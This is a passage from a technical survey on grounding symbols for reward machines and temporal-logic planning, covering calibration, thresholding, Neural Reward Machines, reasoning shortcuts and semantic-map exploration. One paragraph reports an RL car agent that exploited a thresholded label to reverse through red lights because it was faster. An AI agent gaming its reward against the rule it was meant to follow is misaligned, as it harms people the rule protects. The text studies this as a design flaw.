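The odds after a detection are the prior odds multiplied by $s/(1-c)$. For coffee, that is $\frac{2}{106} \times 99 \approx 1.87$, or a probability of 0.65. Raising the posterior to 0.95 requires odds of 19 to 1. With the sensitivity still at 0.99, the detector would have to give no more than about one false alarm per 1,000 coffee-free steps.

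A VLM can supply more than a yes or no, if the designer has access to the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, ask about one proposition at a time and read off the probabilities of "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that the image does not settle the question. If "null" is the likeliest, they set $p = 0.5$. Otherwise they use

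$$p = \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}}.$$

Azran and colleagues add the "null" option because VLMs mostly learn from questions that the image can answer. They argue that there is little reason to expect sensible probabilities from a VLM when the object is out of sight.

The 0.5 here means "no evidence". Azran and colleagues multiply the agent's current odds by $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 when $p = 0.5$, so the agent's estimate doesn't change. An agent that took 0.5 as the probability of coffee on an unseen cell would overestimate that probability by a factor of 27.

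### Testing calibration

A detector is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the proposition is true. To test this, the designer sets aside labelled episodes, groups their steps by the detector's output, and compares the average output in each group with the share of steps where the proposition was true. If a group has 200 steps and an average output of 0.65, the proposition should be true on about 130 of them. If it is true on only 90, the detector is overconfident in that range, and the designer can correct it by fitting a curve that maps outputs to observed frequencies.

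A detector can be well calibrated without being informative. One that outputs 2/108 at every step is perfectly calibrated for an agent that wanders evenly over the grid, but its output doesn't indicate where the coffee is. A better test also scores each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the proposition's true value, which penalizes both vague predictions and confident mistakes.

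Some papers use "calibrated" more loosely. Azran and colleagues prove that their robot eventually finds a workable plan if the VLM is "weakly calibrated", meaning that its probability favours the correct answer by some fixed margin every time. This condition is much stricter than its name suggests. A detector that is calibrated in the usual sense *should* be wrong on a fifth of the steps where it outputs 0.8, but the proof does not allow even one such error on a proposition the robot can see.

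A calibrated classifier can become miscalibrated when the prior changes. Suppose a designer trains a classifier on equal numbers of images with and without coffee, and it outputs 0.99 for a new image. Those odds of 99 to 1 assume that half of all images show coffee. On the OfficeWorld grid, the designer should multiply them by 2/106, the prior odds of coffee there, which lowers the probability to 0.65. This correction works if images of coffee look the same as they did in training, but it can't fix errors caused by a new kind of coffee machine.

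Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the designer should build the test set from whole held-out episodes rather than a random sample of frames. Measuring a low false alarm rate also takes many negative examples. A detector with a false alarm rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 300 independent negative examples, so a perfect score on 300 images cannot show that the rate is well below 1%.

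### Errors over a whole episode

Per-step accuracy is a poor measure of a detector for rare events. A detector that never detects coffee is correct on 106 of 108 cells, an accuracy of 98.1%, but an agent that relies on it will never record the task as complete.

False alarms also add up over an episode, as the Coffee example showed. If a detector has a 1% false alarm rate per step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. With three such detectors running at once, it is 95%. To keep the chance below 5% for a single detector over 100 steps, the designer needs a false alarm rate of about one in 2,000 per step. Real errors are often correlated from step to step, which changes these figures, so the share of test episodes that contain a false alarm is also worth measuring.

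Probabilities can build up in the same way when no detector has fired. Parac and colleagues observed this when they made the coffee, office and decoration detectors noisy together. Their hand-written machine could jump from $u_0$ straight to $u_A$ if coffee and office appeared in the same step. Each step therefore slightly raised the agent's estimated probability that the task was complete, and the program stopped an episode when the terminal states reached a combined probability of one half. A machine the agent learned from noisy records did better than the hand-written one. Parac and colleagues attribute this to the probability of false success building up more slowly, so that fewer episodes stopped early.

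### Why cut-offs are fragile

The simplest way to use a probability is *thresholding*, which treats the proposition as true if its probability is above a cut-off and as false otherwise. The designer can then run an ordinary reward machine on the result. But a small change in the cut-off can stop a detector from ever outputting "true".

Parac and colleagues showed this in the Coffee task with detectors at 80% "sensor confidence", meaning that whenever a detector fires, the agent assigns a posterior probability of 0.8 that the proposition is true. With a cut-off of 0.7, the agent counted every detection as true and learned the task well. With the same detectors and a cut-off of 0.9, it counted no detections as true and could not learn a reward machine.

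Even a very accurate detector may also give only 80% confidence. For coffee, with a prior of 2/108, a posterior of 0.8 requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.995. A cut-off of 0.9 would therefore discard every report from a detector that is right 99.5% of the time. The cut-off of 0.7 is no safer as a general rule, since it would discard every report from the 99% detector, whose posterior is 0.65.

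A cut-off of 0.5 caused the most worrying behaviour in the experiments of Li and colleagues, although it looks neutral. When a car reverses through the junction without a view of the light, the probability of red is usually below 50%, so the thresholded label is "no violation". The agent learned to reverse through, even on red, because this was faster. An agent that used the probability instead of the thresholded label waited for green.

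The same cut-off happened to help in the Kitchen environment, where a cleaning robot can't see which chores are already done until it enters the kitchen. Each chore has a one in three chance of being done, so the thresholded label is "not done", and the robot goes in to look. The label was wrong in about a third of cases, but these errors encouraged the right behaviour, unlike the errors in Traffic Light.

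If a designer has to use a cut-off, it should depend on how bad each mistake is. If missing a red light is nine times as bad as stopping for no reason, the car should stop whenever the probability of red is above 10%. The best cut-off may therefore differ between tasks, even with the same detector.

Robots that plan from a VLM's answers have similar trouble. *ViPlan* (2025) describes episodes that never recover from one wrong answer about whether an action is possible. The planner never tries an action it needs if the VLM wrongly answers no, and it may keep trying an impossible action if the VLM wrongly answers yes.

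Azran and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare all-or-nothing answers with probabilities on simulated household tasks. With all-or-nothing answers, the robot completed 40% of the simple tasks, 21% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. With probabilities, it completed 87%, 57% and 67%. The samples were small (the percentages are consistent with 15, 14 and 9 trials), and the robot using probabilities also had a different planner, which looked for plans that work in all of the likeliest situations. In one task, a radio behind the gripper made it look as if the robot was holding a book. The robot with all-or-nothing answers could set off for the shelf empty-handed, while the robot with probabilities considered both possibilities and chose a plan that worked either way.

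## Learning the grounding from rewards alone

Sometimes nobody has labelled any observations, but the designer knows the reward machine and the agent receives true rewards. The rewards then contain some information about the labels. If the Coffee agent earns 1 on the last step of an episode, the last image must show the office and some earlier image must show coffee. A classifier can learn to label observations from many such clues.

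Researchers call this *semi-supervised symbol grounding*, and it also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Time to Reason* (2026) gives the example of a factory rule, "do not package until inspection has been completed". Each recorded sequence of images has a single label for whether it obeyed the rule, and the model has to work out which images show packaging and which show inspection. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

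### How a Neural Reward Machine learns

An ordinary reward machine can't be used to train a classifier by gradient descent, because a small change in the classifier's output usually doesn't change the label, so the reward doesn't change either. A Neural Reward Machine replaces labels and machine states with probabilities, so the predicted reward varies smoothly with the classifier's parameters $\theta$.

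The method assumes that exactly one symbol holds at each step, where "nothing here" counts as a symbol. It also attaches rewards to machine states instead of transitions. At step $t$ it computes

$$p_t = g_\theta(s_t), \qquad b_t = \sum_i p_t[i]\; b_{t-1} M_i, \qquad \hat{r}_t = b_t R.$$

The classifier $g_\theta$ turns the observation $s_t$ into a probability $p_t[i]$ for each symbol $i$. The row vector $b_t$ is the belief over machine states. Each matrix $M_i$ encodes the machine's state transitions on symbol $i$, and $R$ encodes the reward for each state. The result $\hat{r}_t$ gives a probability for each possible reward.

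Take the Coffee task without decorations, so that the symbols are "coffee", "office" and "nothing" and the states are $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_A$. Only $u_A$ pays a reward of 1. In the first image, the classifier gives coffee a probability of 0.6. The machine starts in $u_0$, and only coffee moves it, so the belief becomes $(0.4, 0.6, 0)$. In the second image, the classifier outputs 0.1 for coffee, 0.7 for the office and 0.2 for nothing:

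| Symbol | Probability | Belief if this symbol holds | Contribution to the new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.10, 0) |
| office | 0.7 | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | (0.28, 0, 0.42) |
| nothing | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0.08, 0.12, 0) |
| Total | 1 | | (0.36, 0.22, 0.42) |

The predicted probability of a reward of 1 is therefore 0.42. If the agent receives 1, the training loss is $-\ln 0.42 \approx 0.87$. Since $0.42 = 0.6 \times 0.7$, this splits into $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ for the first image and $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ for the second. Gradient descent raises the probability of coffee in the first image and of the office in the second. The gradient is larger for coffee because the classifier gave it a lower probability. If the reward is 0, the loss is $-\ln 0.58 \approx 0.54$, and training lowers both probabilities.

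Meanwhile, the agent learns a policy that takes the observation and the current belief as inputs. In the experiments of Umili and colleagues, the agent retrained the classifier on its recorded episodes every 120 episodes. The classifier starts with random parameters, so the early beliefs are wrong, and the policy has to learn from an input whose meaning keeps changing.

They tested eight tasks in a small grid world modelled on Minecraft, where the agent saw either its coordinates or an image of the grid. The agent earned more reward than one with a recurrent network and no task structure, and nearly as much as one given the true labels, especially when it saw coordinates. However, the items stayed in the same cells in every episode, and Pannacci and colleagues later observed that a fixed layout reduces grounding to recognizing one image per symbol.

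### Why sparse rewards teach so little

One task in that grid world is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. Its machine has eight states, one for each combination of items already visited. If only reaching the final state gives a reward, the classifier learns almost nothing from an unsuccessful episode. A successful episode shows that the last image contains one of the three items, but not which one.

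Umili and colleagues therefore used denser rewards, which depend on how many steps the machine is from its final state. The eight states then share four reward values, for zero, one, two or three places visited. The reward changes when the agent reaches a new place, which identifies the relevant image.

Whoever provides the denser reward has to know the true machine state, which normally means having the true labels. A simulator can do this, but a human supervisor who only judges the finished task cannot. The denser reward is therefore hardest to provide when true labels are missing, which is also when designers most need to learn a grounding from rewards.

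Forbidden places are easier to learn, because the penalty comes as soon as the agent enters one. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes agents that learned to avoid the forbidden symbols but never reached their targets. It attributes poor results with Neural Reward Machines to insufficient feedback for grounding. Dewidar and Umili, whose agents learn both the machine and the grounding, attribute their better results on avoidance tasks to immediate penalties.

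### Reasoning shortcuts

Dense rewards can still leave the grounding ambiguous. Suppose a kitchen robot must visit the milk and the sugar in any order, and its classifier swaps the two. The table compares the true reward at the end of several episodes with the reward predicted by the classifier and machine. The last column is for a different task, where the robot must visit the milk first.

| Places visited | Classifier's output | Any order: true, predicted | Milk first: true, predicted |
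|---|---|---|---|
| milk | sugar | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| sugar, sugar | milk, milk | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| milk, sugar | sugar, milk | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| sugar, milk | milk, sugar | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

For the any-order task, every prediction is correct. Adding a reward for the first item would not help, because the robot would earn it for either milk or sugar. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls such a wrong assignment a *reasoning shortcut*. It fits the training signal perfectly, so collecting more data does not help the agent distinguish it from the right assignment.

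The robot can still do the any-order task perfectly. Its belief is "has visited sugar" when it has visited milk, but the names make no difference because the policy learns by trial and error what to do in each machine state. If somebody reuses the classifier for a task that involves fetching only sugar, however, the robot fetches milk.

Marconato and colleagues give a more dangerous example, in which a car has to stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A classifier that confuses the two still produces the right decision every time. But if a designer reuses it in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might fail to stop for pedestrians. Formal verification does not prevent this, because a proof that the vehicle always stops for "pedestrian" applies to whatever the classifier labels "pedestrian".

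Umili and colleagues count shortcuts by treating each one as a renaming $\alpha : \mathcal{P} \to \mathcal{P}$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is now the set of symbols. A renaming survives if it leaves the machine's output unchanged on every possible sequence. With five symbols there are $5^5 = 3125$ renamings, including the correct one, which changes nothing. These are some of their counts:

| Task | Surviving renamings |
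|---|---|
| Visit $a$ and $b$ in any order | 54 |
| Visit $a$, then $b$ | 27 |
| Visit $a$ and $b$ in any order, never $c$ | 8 |
| Visit $a$, then $b$, never $c$ | 4 |

In the first task, $a$ and $b$ can keep their names or swap, which gives 2 possibilities. Each of the other three symbols can take any of those three names, which gives $3^3 = 27$, for a total of $2 \times 27 = 54$. Fixing the order of $a$ and $b$ rules out the swap. Forbidding $c$ gives it a distinct role, so only two irrelevant symbols can still be confused and the 27 falls to $2^2 = 4$.

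A raw count of these renamings therefore overstates the danger for a single task, since most of them only mix up things that the task ignores. Checking which symbols the surviving renamings confuse is more useful. The designer can do this before training, because the calculation needs only the machine. The algorithm of Umili and colleagues tries each renaming on short sequences, discards it at the first mismatch, and lengthens a sequence only where that could change the result. On their tasks it took less than a second on average, compared with about seven minutes for a brute-force search.

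These shortcuts fit even all possible data, and a real agent sees much less, so more shortcuts can fit what it sees. Suppose the Coffee agent always passes the mail room on its way from the coffee machine to the office. A classifier that outputs "coffee" in the mail room and "nothing" at the coffee machine then predicts every reward correctly. The agent can detect the mistake only from an episode in which it reaches the office after visiting just one of the two places. A policy that has settled on one good route may never produce such an episode, so some continued exploration is worthwhile.

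### What narrows the choice

The most natural remedy in reinforcement learning is to train one classifier on several tasks, because this leaves only the renamings that fit the rewards of every task. In the kitchen example, the any-order task allows the swap but the milk-first task rules it out, so an agent that practises both can learn which proposition is which from rewards alone.

The extra task has to treat the confused symbols differently. A task such as "Visit the milk, the sugar and the honey in any order" treats them alike, so it would leave the swap intact. Marconato and colleagues make the same point with a model that learns to read digits from the results of calculations. In their example with training pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), the sum alone allows wrong readings, and some remain even if the model also learns whether the first digit is larger. They write that learning the product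 instead of this comparison removes every wrong reading, but a model that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both the sum and the product right. The model must learn the sum, the product and the comparison to rule out every wrong reading. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a procedure that checks whether a set of rules leaves only the intended assignment, and another that adds rules until it does.

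A few labels can also help a lot. One labelled picture of milk is enough to expose the swap, provided the classifier treats other pictures of milk the same way. According to Marconato and colleagues, a handful of labelled examples per symbol can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling does, if images of different symbols form well-separated clusters in the network's internal representation. That condition is demanding in a cluttered kitchen, but a few labels take so little effort that a designer who can get them should.

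Without labels, the designer can train several classifiers from different random starting points and compare them. If they all predict the rewards well but disagree about which image shows milk, the rewards are not enough to determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rewards are enough, because all the classifiers may have found the same shortcut.

### Ten thousand tasks and one classifier

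Pannacci and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of the multi-task remedy, training a classifier and a policy together on a fixed set of 10,000 temporal-logic formulas. Each episode has one formula as its task. The agent receives 1 when it satisfies the formula, −1 when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise.

At each step, the classifier picks the most likely symbol for the current image, and the program rewrites the formula to express what remains to be done. A graph neural network encodes the rewritten formula, and the policy uses this encoding and the image to choose an action. Pannacci and colleagues trained the graph neural network beforehand in a toy environment where each action simply produces a symbol, then froze it. This gave the policy one stable input while the classifier was still changing.

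The classifier learns through Neural Reward Machines, one for each formula, which all share the classifier's parameters. Translating formulas into machines is too slow to do during training, so Pannacci and colleagues prepared the 10,000 machines in advance. They also trained the classifier only on informative episodes, which either had a reward of 1 or −1 or ended with the rewritten formula at "true" or "false" although the reward stayed at 0. In the second kind, the classifier must have made a mistake.

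They used two environments:

- The grid world has 7 by 7 cells and five kinds of item, each in two cells. The agent sees a small colour image centred on itself.
- FlatWorld is a continuous plane with coloured circular zones, through which the agent moves by choosing a velocity.

Both environments place the items or zones at random in every episode, so the classifier cannot memorize locations. In each, one family of tasks requires the agent to complete sequences, and the other also forbids one symbol until the task is complete. After training, the agents faced new formulas with longer sequences or more of them. In the grid world, for example, training sequences had at most five steps, and the longer new ones had 15.

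The comparison agents were one with the true grounding, which serves as an upper bound, and the method of Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*. The latter has a small recurrent network for each proposition and each logical operator, and connects them in the shape of the formula. It was the only earlier multi-task method that did without a known grounding. The table gives average returns, where 1 means success in every episode:

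| Environment and tasks | Formulas | Learned grounding | True grounding | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, sequences | As in training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| | Longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| | More sequences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.842 |
| Grid world, avoidance | As in training | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| | Longer sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| | More sequences | 0.962 | 0.964 | −0.012 |
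| FlatWorld, sequences | As in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| | Longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.805 |
| | More sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance | As in training | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |
| | Longer sequences | −0.207 | −0.175 | −0.250 |
| | More sequences | −0.185 | −0.152 | −0.299 |

In the grid world, the grounding classifier converged within a million frames, about 5% of a training run. It converged faster on the avoidance tasks, where mistakes bring immediate penalties. The agent also completed tasks much faster than the earlier method did. On sequence tasks like those in training, its average discounted return was 0.488, equivalent to receiving a reward of 1 after about 12 steps. The earlier method averaged 0.170, equivalent to about 29 steps.

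The classifier was less accurate in FlatWorld, at a little over 95%, because it is hard to tell from the image whether the agent is just inside or just outside a zone. Random errors at that rate would soon add up over an episode, but the agent still succeeded almost every time on the sequence tasks it had trained for. This is presumably because many of the classifier's errors occur at the edge of a zone and disappear as the agent moves further in. On tasks with more sequences, the agent scored 0.930 with the learned grounding and 0.983 with the true one.

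Every method failed the avoidance tasks in FlatWorld, including the agent with the true grounding, so faulty perception cannot be the main reason. The classifier exceeded 95% accuracy there, even though the policy that used it performed very poorly. It could learn from failed episodes because each reward of −1 is evidence about what the agent has just touched. A designer who sees poor returns should therefore test the classifier separately before blaming it.

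The results depend on the assumption that exactly one proposition holds at a time. Pannacci and colleagues kept the FlatWorld zones from overlapping to satisfy it. They note that the assumption doesn't limit generality in principle, because each combination of propositions can count as one symbol. But ten independent propositions would give 1,024 symbols, many of them too rare to learn from occasional rewards. A car that has to recognize a red light and a pedestrian in the same image needs a different classifier, with a separate output for each proposition.

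The images were also clean drawings, and every proposition concerned the agent's own location. Pannacci and colleagues leave noisy observations and other kinds of proposition to future work. Their experiments show that rewards from many tasks can replace labels when the images determine the symbols almost perfectly, but they don't test conditions such as slush on a camera lens.

### Testing the observation directly

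Some observations make a learned classifier unnecessary. If the agent receives its coordinates, "at the coffee machine" is just a range of numbers. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, put such conditions on the machine's transitions in place of labels. For the coffee machine at (3, 6), the condition for moving from $u_0$ to $u_1$ could be

$$3 \le x < 4 \;\wedge\; 6 \le y < 7.$$

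The machine takes a transition whose condition, or *guard*, the observation satisfies. Every possible observation must satisfy at least one guard, and none may satisfy two guards that lead to different states. Krug and Neider prove that Q-learning keeps its usual guarantees when such a machine is known, as it does with an ordinary reward machine.

The environment no longer has to output labels, which makes standard simulators easier to use, but someone still has to specify details such as where the coffee is. With the same random seeds, the method gave exactly the same results as ordinary reward machines with labels. Krug and Neider expected this because each guard replaces one label.

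The second algorithm can learn the guards from rewards. The designer supplies only a template, such as a box with unknown edges, and the number of guards per machine state. Whenever the current machine predicts the wrong reward, the algorithm stores that episode and uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine that reproduces every stored reward. In a discrete version of OfficeWorld, the agent learned an optimal policy. In a continuous version, its policy was good but not optimal, and the algorithm estimated one edge of an office at about 4.99995 instead of 5.

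Guards work well when observations consist of a few meaningful, accurate numbers, such as position, speed or temperature. In one test task, a car had to return to a valley and almost stop, which is easy to express as limits on position and velocity. Guards don't suit camera images, because a box over a 56 by 56 colour image needs an interval for each of 9,408 numbers, and no such box separates pictures of coffee machines from pictures of cupboards.

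Sensor noise is a problem even when the inputs are coordinates. If the position reading is off by half a metre, an agent just outside the office may satisfy the guard for being inside, so the guard behaves like any other noisy detector. Noise also makes the guards harder to learn, because the solver must reproduce every stored reward exactly. If two episodes had the same readings but different rewards, no solution would exist.

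## Exploring to find out where propositions hold

A robot that knows its task and its detectors' error rates may still have to explore to find out which room is the office, and the hard part is deciding when it has explored enough.

### A map of probabilities

A *semantic map* stores the probability that each proposition holds at each location. The agent of Verginis and colleagues stores these probabilities too. *Collaborative rover-copter path planning and exploration with temporal logic specifications* (Hashimoto, Tsumagari and Ushio, 2021) uses a semantic map for a rover and a helicopter like those NASA sent to Mars. The rover carries out a temporal-logic task, the helicopter scouts for it, and both update the same map.

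After each look at a cell, the robot multiplies its odds by a factor that depends on the detector's sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \begin{cases} s/(1-c) & \text{if the detector fires} \\ (1-s)/c & \text{if it stays silent.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a cell on the short route to the office has a 20% chance of containing a decoration, and the decoration detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The robot looks three times:

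| Look | Detector | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability of a decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before looking) | | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | fires | 8 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | silent | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 3 | fires | 8 | 3.56 | 0.78 |

The order of the looks doesn't affect the final probability, so the robot only has to store one number per proposition and cell.

The error rates usually depend on where the robot stands. Hashimoto and colleagues set both the sensitivity and the specificity at distance $d$ to $0.5 + M(1 - d^2/R^2)^2$, where $R$ is the sensor's range. With $M = 0.4$, the detector is right 90% of the time at zero distance, 72.5% at half range and 50% at the limit, where an observation carries no information. One detection at zero distance is stronger evidence than two at half range.

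Storing a separate probability for each cell also loses information. Suppose a building has exactly one office, which is equally likely to be room A or room B. Finding that A is not the office shows that B is, but a map that updates each room separately would leave B at 50%. Before either room is observed, the map would also imply a 25% chance that there is no office.

### When repeated looks count as new evidence

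Multiplying the odds after every look assumes that the errors are independent given the truth about the cell. This is reasonable for flickering light or electrical noise in a sensor, but it fails for a lookalike such as the brown cupboard, which causes the same mistake in every frame.

Repeated detections help much less when some false alarms recur. With the 99% coffee detector in OfficeWorld, a second, independent detection raises the probability of coffee from 65% to 99.5%. If half of the false alarms instead come from lookalikes that fool the detector every time, two detections in a row have a probability of about 0.98 at a coffee machine and 0.005 elsewhere. The second detection then raises the probability of coffee only to 79%, and a third leaves it there.

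A cautious designer can count all observations from the same position as one, and have the robot change its viewpoint or use another sensor before it updates the map again. A better approach is to measure how much the errors in repeated observations depend on each other, by checking in labelled episodes how often a second observation repeats the previous one's error.

Evidence can also go out of date. If people move the decorations every night, yesterday's observations are little help in locating them today, so the robot should let its probabilities drift back towards the prior.

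### Whether to look again

Looking is useful only if the result could change what the robot does. Consider the cell from the table before the robot has looked at it. Suppose finishing the task earns a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and breaking a decoration makes the total reward 0. The short route takes 10 steps and a detour takes 30, so their total rewards are 0.90 and 0.70 if nothing goes wrong.

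Without looking, the short route is worth $0.8 \times 0.90 = 0.72$, slightly more than the detour. If the robot looks first, the detector fires with probability $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.24$, and the robot then takes the detour. Otherwise it takes the short route. The expected payoff is

$$0.24 \times 0.70 + (0.8 \times 0.9) \times 0.90 = 0.816.$$

The *value of information* of this look is $0.816 - 0.72 = 0.096$, so the robot should look if doing so takes at most nine steps.

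After an alarm, a single further look is worth nothing, because even if the detector stays silent, the probability of a decoration is still 31% and the short route is worth only 0.62. But two silent looks in a row would lower the probability to 9% and make the short route worth 0.82. If the robot looks again, and then a third time only if the second look was silent, it gains 0.035 on average and loses about 0.014 to the time spent looking, at one step per look. A robot that evaluates each look separately would therefore stop looking too early.

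Calculating the value of every possible sequence of looks means solving a POMDP. *Integrated Control and Active Perception in POMDPs for Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) sets the problem up this way, with separate actions for moving and for perceiving. Most methods instead plan as if the current map were final, and replan when it changes. This takes much less computation, but it ignores the value of what the agent could learn by looking, so the designer has to add a reason to look.

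Hashimoto and colleagues send the helicopter to cells with a high score

$$W(x) = \sum_{a} H(b(x, a)) + \alpha\, b_{\max}(x).$$

Here $b(x, a)$ is the map's probability for proposition $a$ in cell $x$, and $H$ is its entropy, which is 1 when the probability is 0.5 and 0 when the probability is 0 or 1. The term $b_{\max}(x)$ is the estimated probability that the rover will soon reach $x$ on its current plan, and $\alpha$ is a weight. Scoring cells by entropy alone would send the helicopter to uncertain cells even if the rover will never visit them. Adding the two terms is a crude fix because a cell on the rover's path still scores well after the helicopter has determined which propositions hold there, a problem that multiplying the terms would avoid.

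Choosing what to look at in this way is called *active perception*. *Task-Oriented Active Perception and Planning in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu, 2020) builds it into the planning loop. The agent updates its map, tests whether the map has changed enough to matter, works out the most likely labels, takes one action and then looks for an informative observation. Relying only on the most likely labels would be risky, because the cell with a 20% chance of a decoration would count as clear, so the method also has to assess the plan's chance of success. *Efficient Data Processing and Trustworthy Decision Making through Structured Task Representation* (Ghasemi, Bulgur and colleagues) reports that replanning and active perception each improved performance in a navigation task, although replanning took more computation.

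### Propositions that change between visits

Some planning methods assume that labels are drawn anew at every visit, so the robot doesn't have to decide what to remember. In *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) assume that the robot knows how likely each proposition is to be true in each region, but sees whether it is true only on arrival. They consider this reasonable when propositions, such as whether a parking space is free, change faster than the robot travels.

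The robot can then treat each pair of region and observed label as a state, combine it with the state of the task automaton, and solve for the policy with the highest probability of success. In the paper's example, a robot collects surveillance jobs and goes to one of two regions to observe an event. In one region, the event occurs on 80% of visits. The combined model has 780 states, and the paper's program solved it in about seven seconds. The robot succeeds with probability 1 because it can keep returning until the event occurs.

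That conclusion depends on the event being drawn independently on each visit. If the event instead had an 80% chance of always occurring there and a 20% chance of never occurring, the same policy would keep the robot circling forever in one case out of five.

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction*, Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2020) also assume that labels are drawn afresh on each visit, but not that the probabilities are known. Their robot uses Q-learning and observes only its current state and the true label there. For tasks such as "visit all three bases again and again", the automaton also records which bases the robot still has to visit in the current round, so that each one earns a reward. They prove that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the policy that maximizes expected discounted reward also maximizes the probability of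 satisfying the task.

This objective makes the robot very cautious. In a simulated office where doors are sometimes closed and the robot sometimes slips into the wrong room, the robot learned to avoid one corridor entirely because a slip there could take it into a forbidden room. A robot penalized for each step might accept that risk to save time.

### Places that are fixed but unknown

A robot looking for an office that is in only one of two rooms needs to remember what it has ruled out. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, the robot replaces its probabilities for a cell with the true label when the cell comes within sensor range. It plans again if the label differs from what it believed.

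The reward is $-\beta$ for each step and 0 once the task is complete. A step that violates the task costs $\beta/(1-\gamma)$, which is exactly the discounted cost of walking on forever. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are:

- −100 if the robot never finishes;
- −100 if it violates the task, no matter when;
- about −9.6 if it finishes in 10 steps.

An expected return above −100 therefore means that the policy has some chance of finishing. This leads to a simple proof that the robot always succeeds, provided that its beliefs never rule out success and it sees the exact labels of at least all neighbouring cells before it moves. At each stage the robot either completes the task or uncovers a new label, and there are finitely many labels to uncover.

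With noisy labels, this reward can be dangerous. The robot would choose a 10-step route with a 10% chance of a violation over a safe 30-step route, because the first has an expected return of about −18.6 and the second has −26. A designer with an imperfect detector should set the penalty for violations separately, according to how bad they are.

The experiments compared the method with an earlier planner by Guo and Zavlanos on 500 random 6 by 6 maps, where the robot had to pick something up and deliver it:

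| Method | Maps completed | Mean path length | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 500 | 9.75 | 9.0 |
| Guo and Zavlanos, planned once | 139 | 6 | 6 |
| Guo and Zavlanos, with belief updates | 500 | 10.67 | 8.5 |

The planner that planned once assumes that labels appear and disappear, so in the other 361 maps the robot got stuck waiting for a label that would never appear. Updating its beliefs eliminated this problem. The new method's further advantage is smaller. Its paths were shorter on average, but its median path was slightly longer.

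While the map is incomplete, making progress on the task can be a mistake. Taheri and Aksaray (2026), in *Temporal-Logic-Aware Frontier-Based Exploration*, give the robot no initial probabilities and consider tasks with alternatives, such as "reach $a$ before $b$, or reach $b$ before $a$ and then find $c$". If the robot reaches $b$ first, finding $a$ no longer completes the task, and the building may contain no $c$. They call the resulting automaton state a *commit state*, meaning that some sequence of labels would complete the task from the start but not from there. Having coffee is not a commit state in the Coffee task, because every sequence that works from $u_0$ also works from $u_1$. Commit states depend only on the task, so the robot can find them before it sets off and then explore in a way that keeps its alternatives open. This method also assumes exact labels within sensor range.

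### From small grids to real buildings

Most of these methods use a table that lists every combination of place and task state. The largest grid Cai and colleagues used had 1,600 cells. In *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments*, calculating one policy took 0.17 seconds for 100 cells and 28 seconds for 2,500, and the robot may have to replan many times. By comparison, a floor of 50 by 50 metres divided into 5-centimetre squares has a million cells.

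Hashimoto and colleagues leave the beliefs out of the planner's state, which helps a lot, but they still keep a table of places. Another approach is to plan over objects instead of cells. In *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues have several robots in a building with known walls plan over landmarks whose positions and classes are uncertain.

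Salanova, Morilla and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments*, go further and start with no map. A VLM names the objects and rooms in each image, and the robot collects them in a graph. It then chooses between reaching an object it needs now, searching near related objects (a microwave suggests a fridge), and exploring the edge of the known space. They tested this in photorealistic simulated homes, with 36 episodes for each type of mission. The table compares it with exploring everything first and with a planner based on the work of Kantaros and colleagues, which searches for whatever the current stage needs:

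| Mission | Explore everything first | Search for the current stage | Salanova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one object | 63.9% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Visit three in order | 55.6% | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| Visit two, avoid a third | 0% | 77.8% | 80.6% |
| Complete two sequences | 11.1% | 58.3% | 63.9% |
| Complete either of two missions with restrictions | 0% | 61.1% | 72.2% |

Exploring everything first fails when the mission forbids something, because the robot walks into it while making the map. The new method's gains over searching by stage were small, at most four more successes in 36 episodes, but it was often more efficient. On the avoidance missions, its successful runs averaged 23.5 metres, compared with 38.9.

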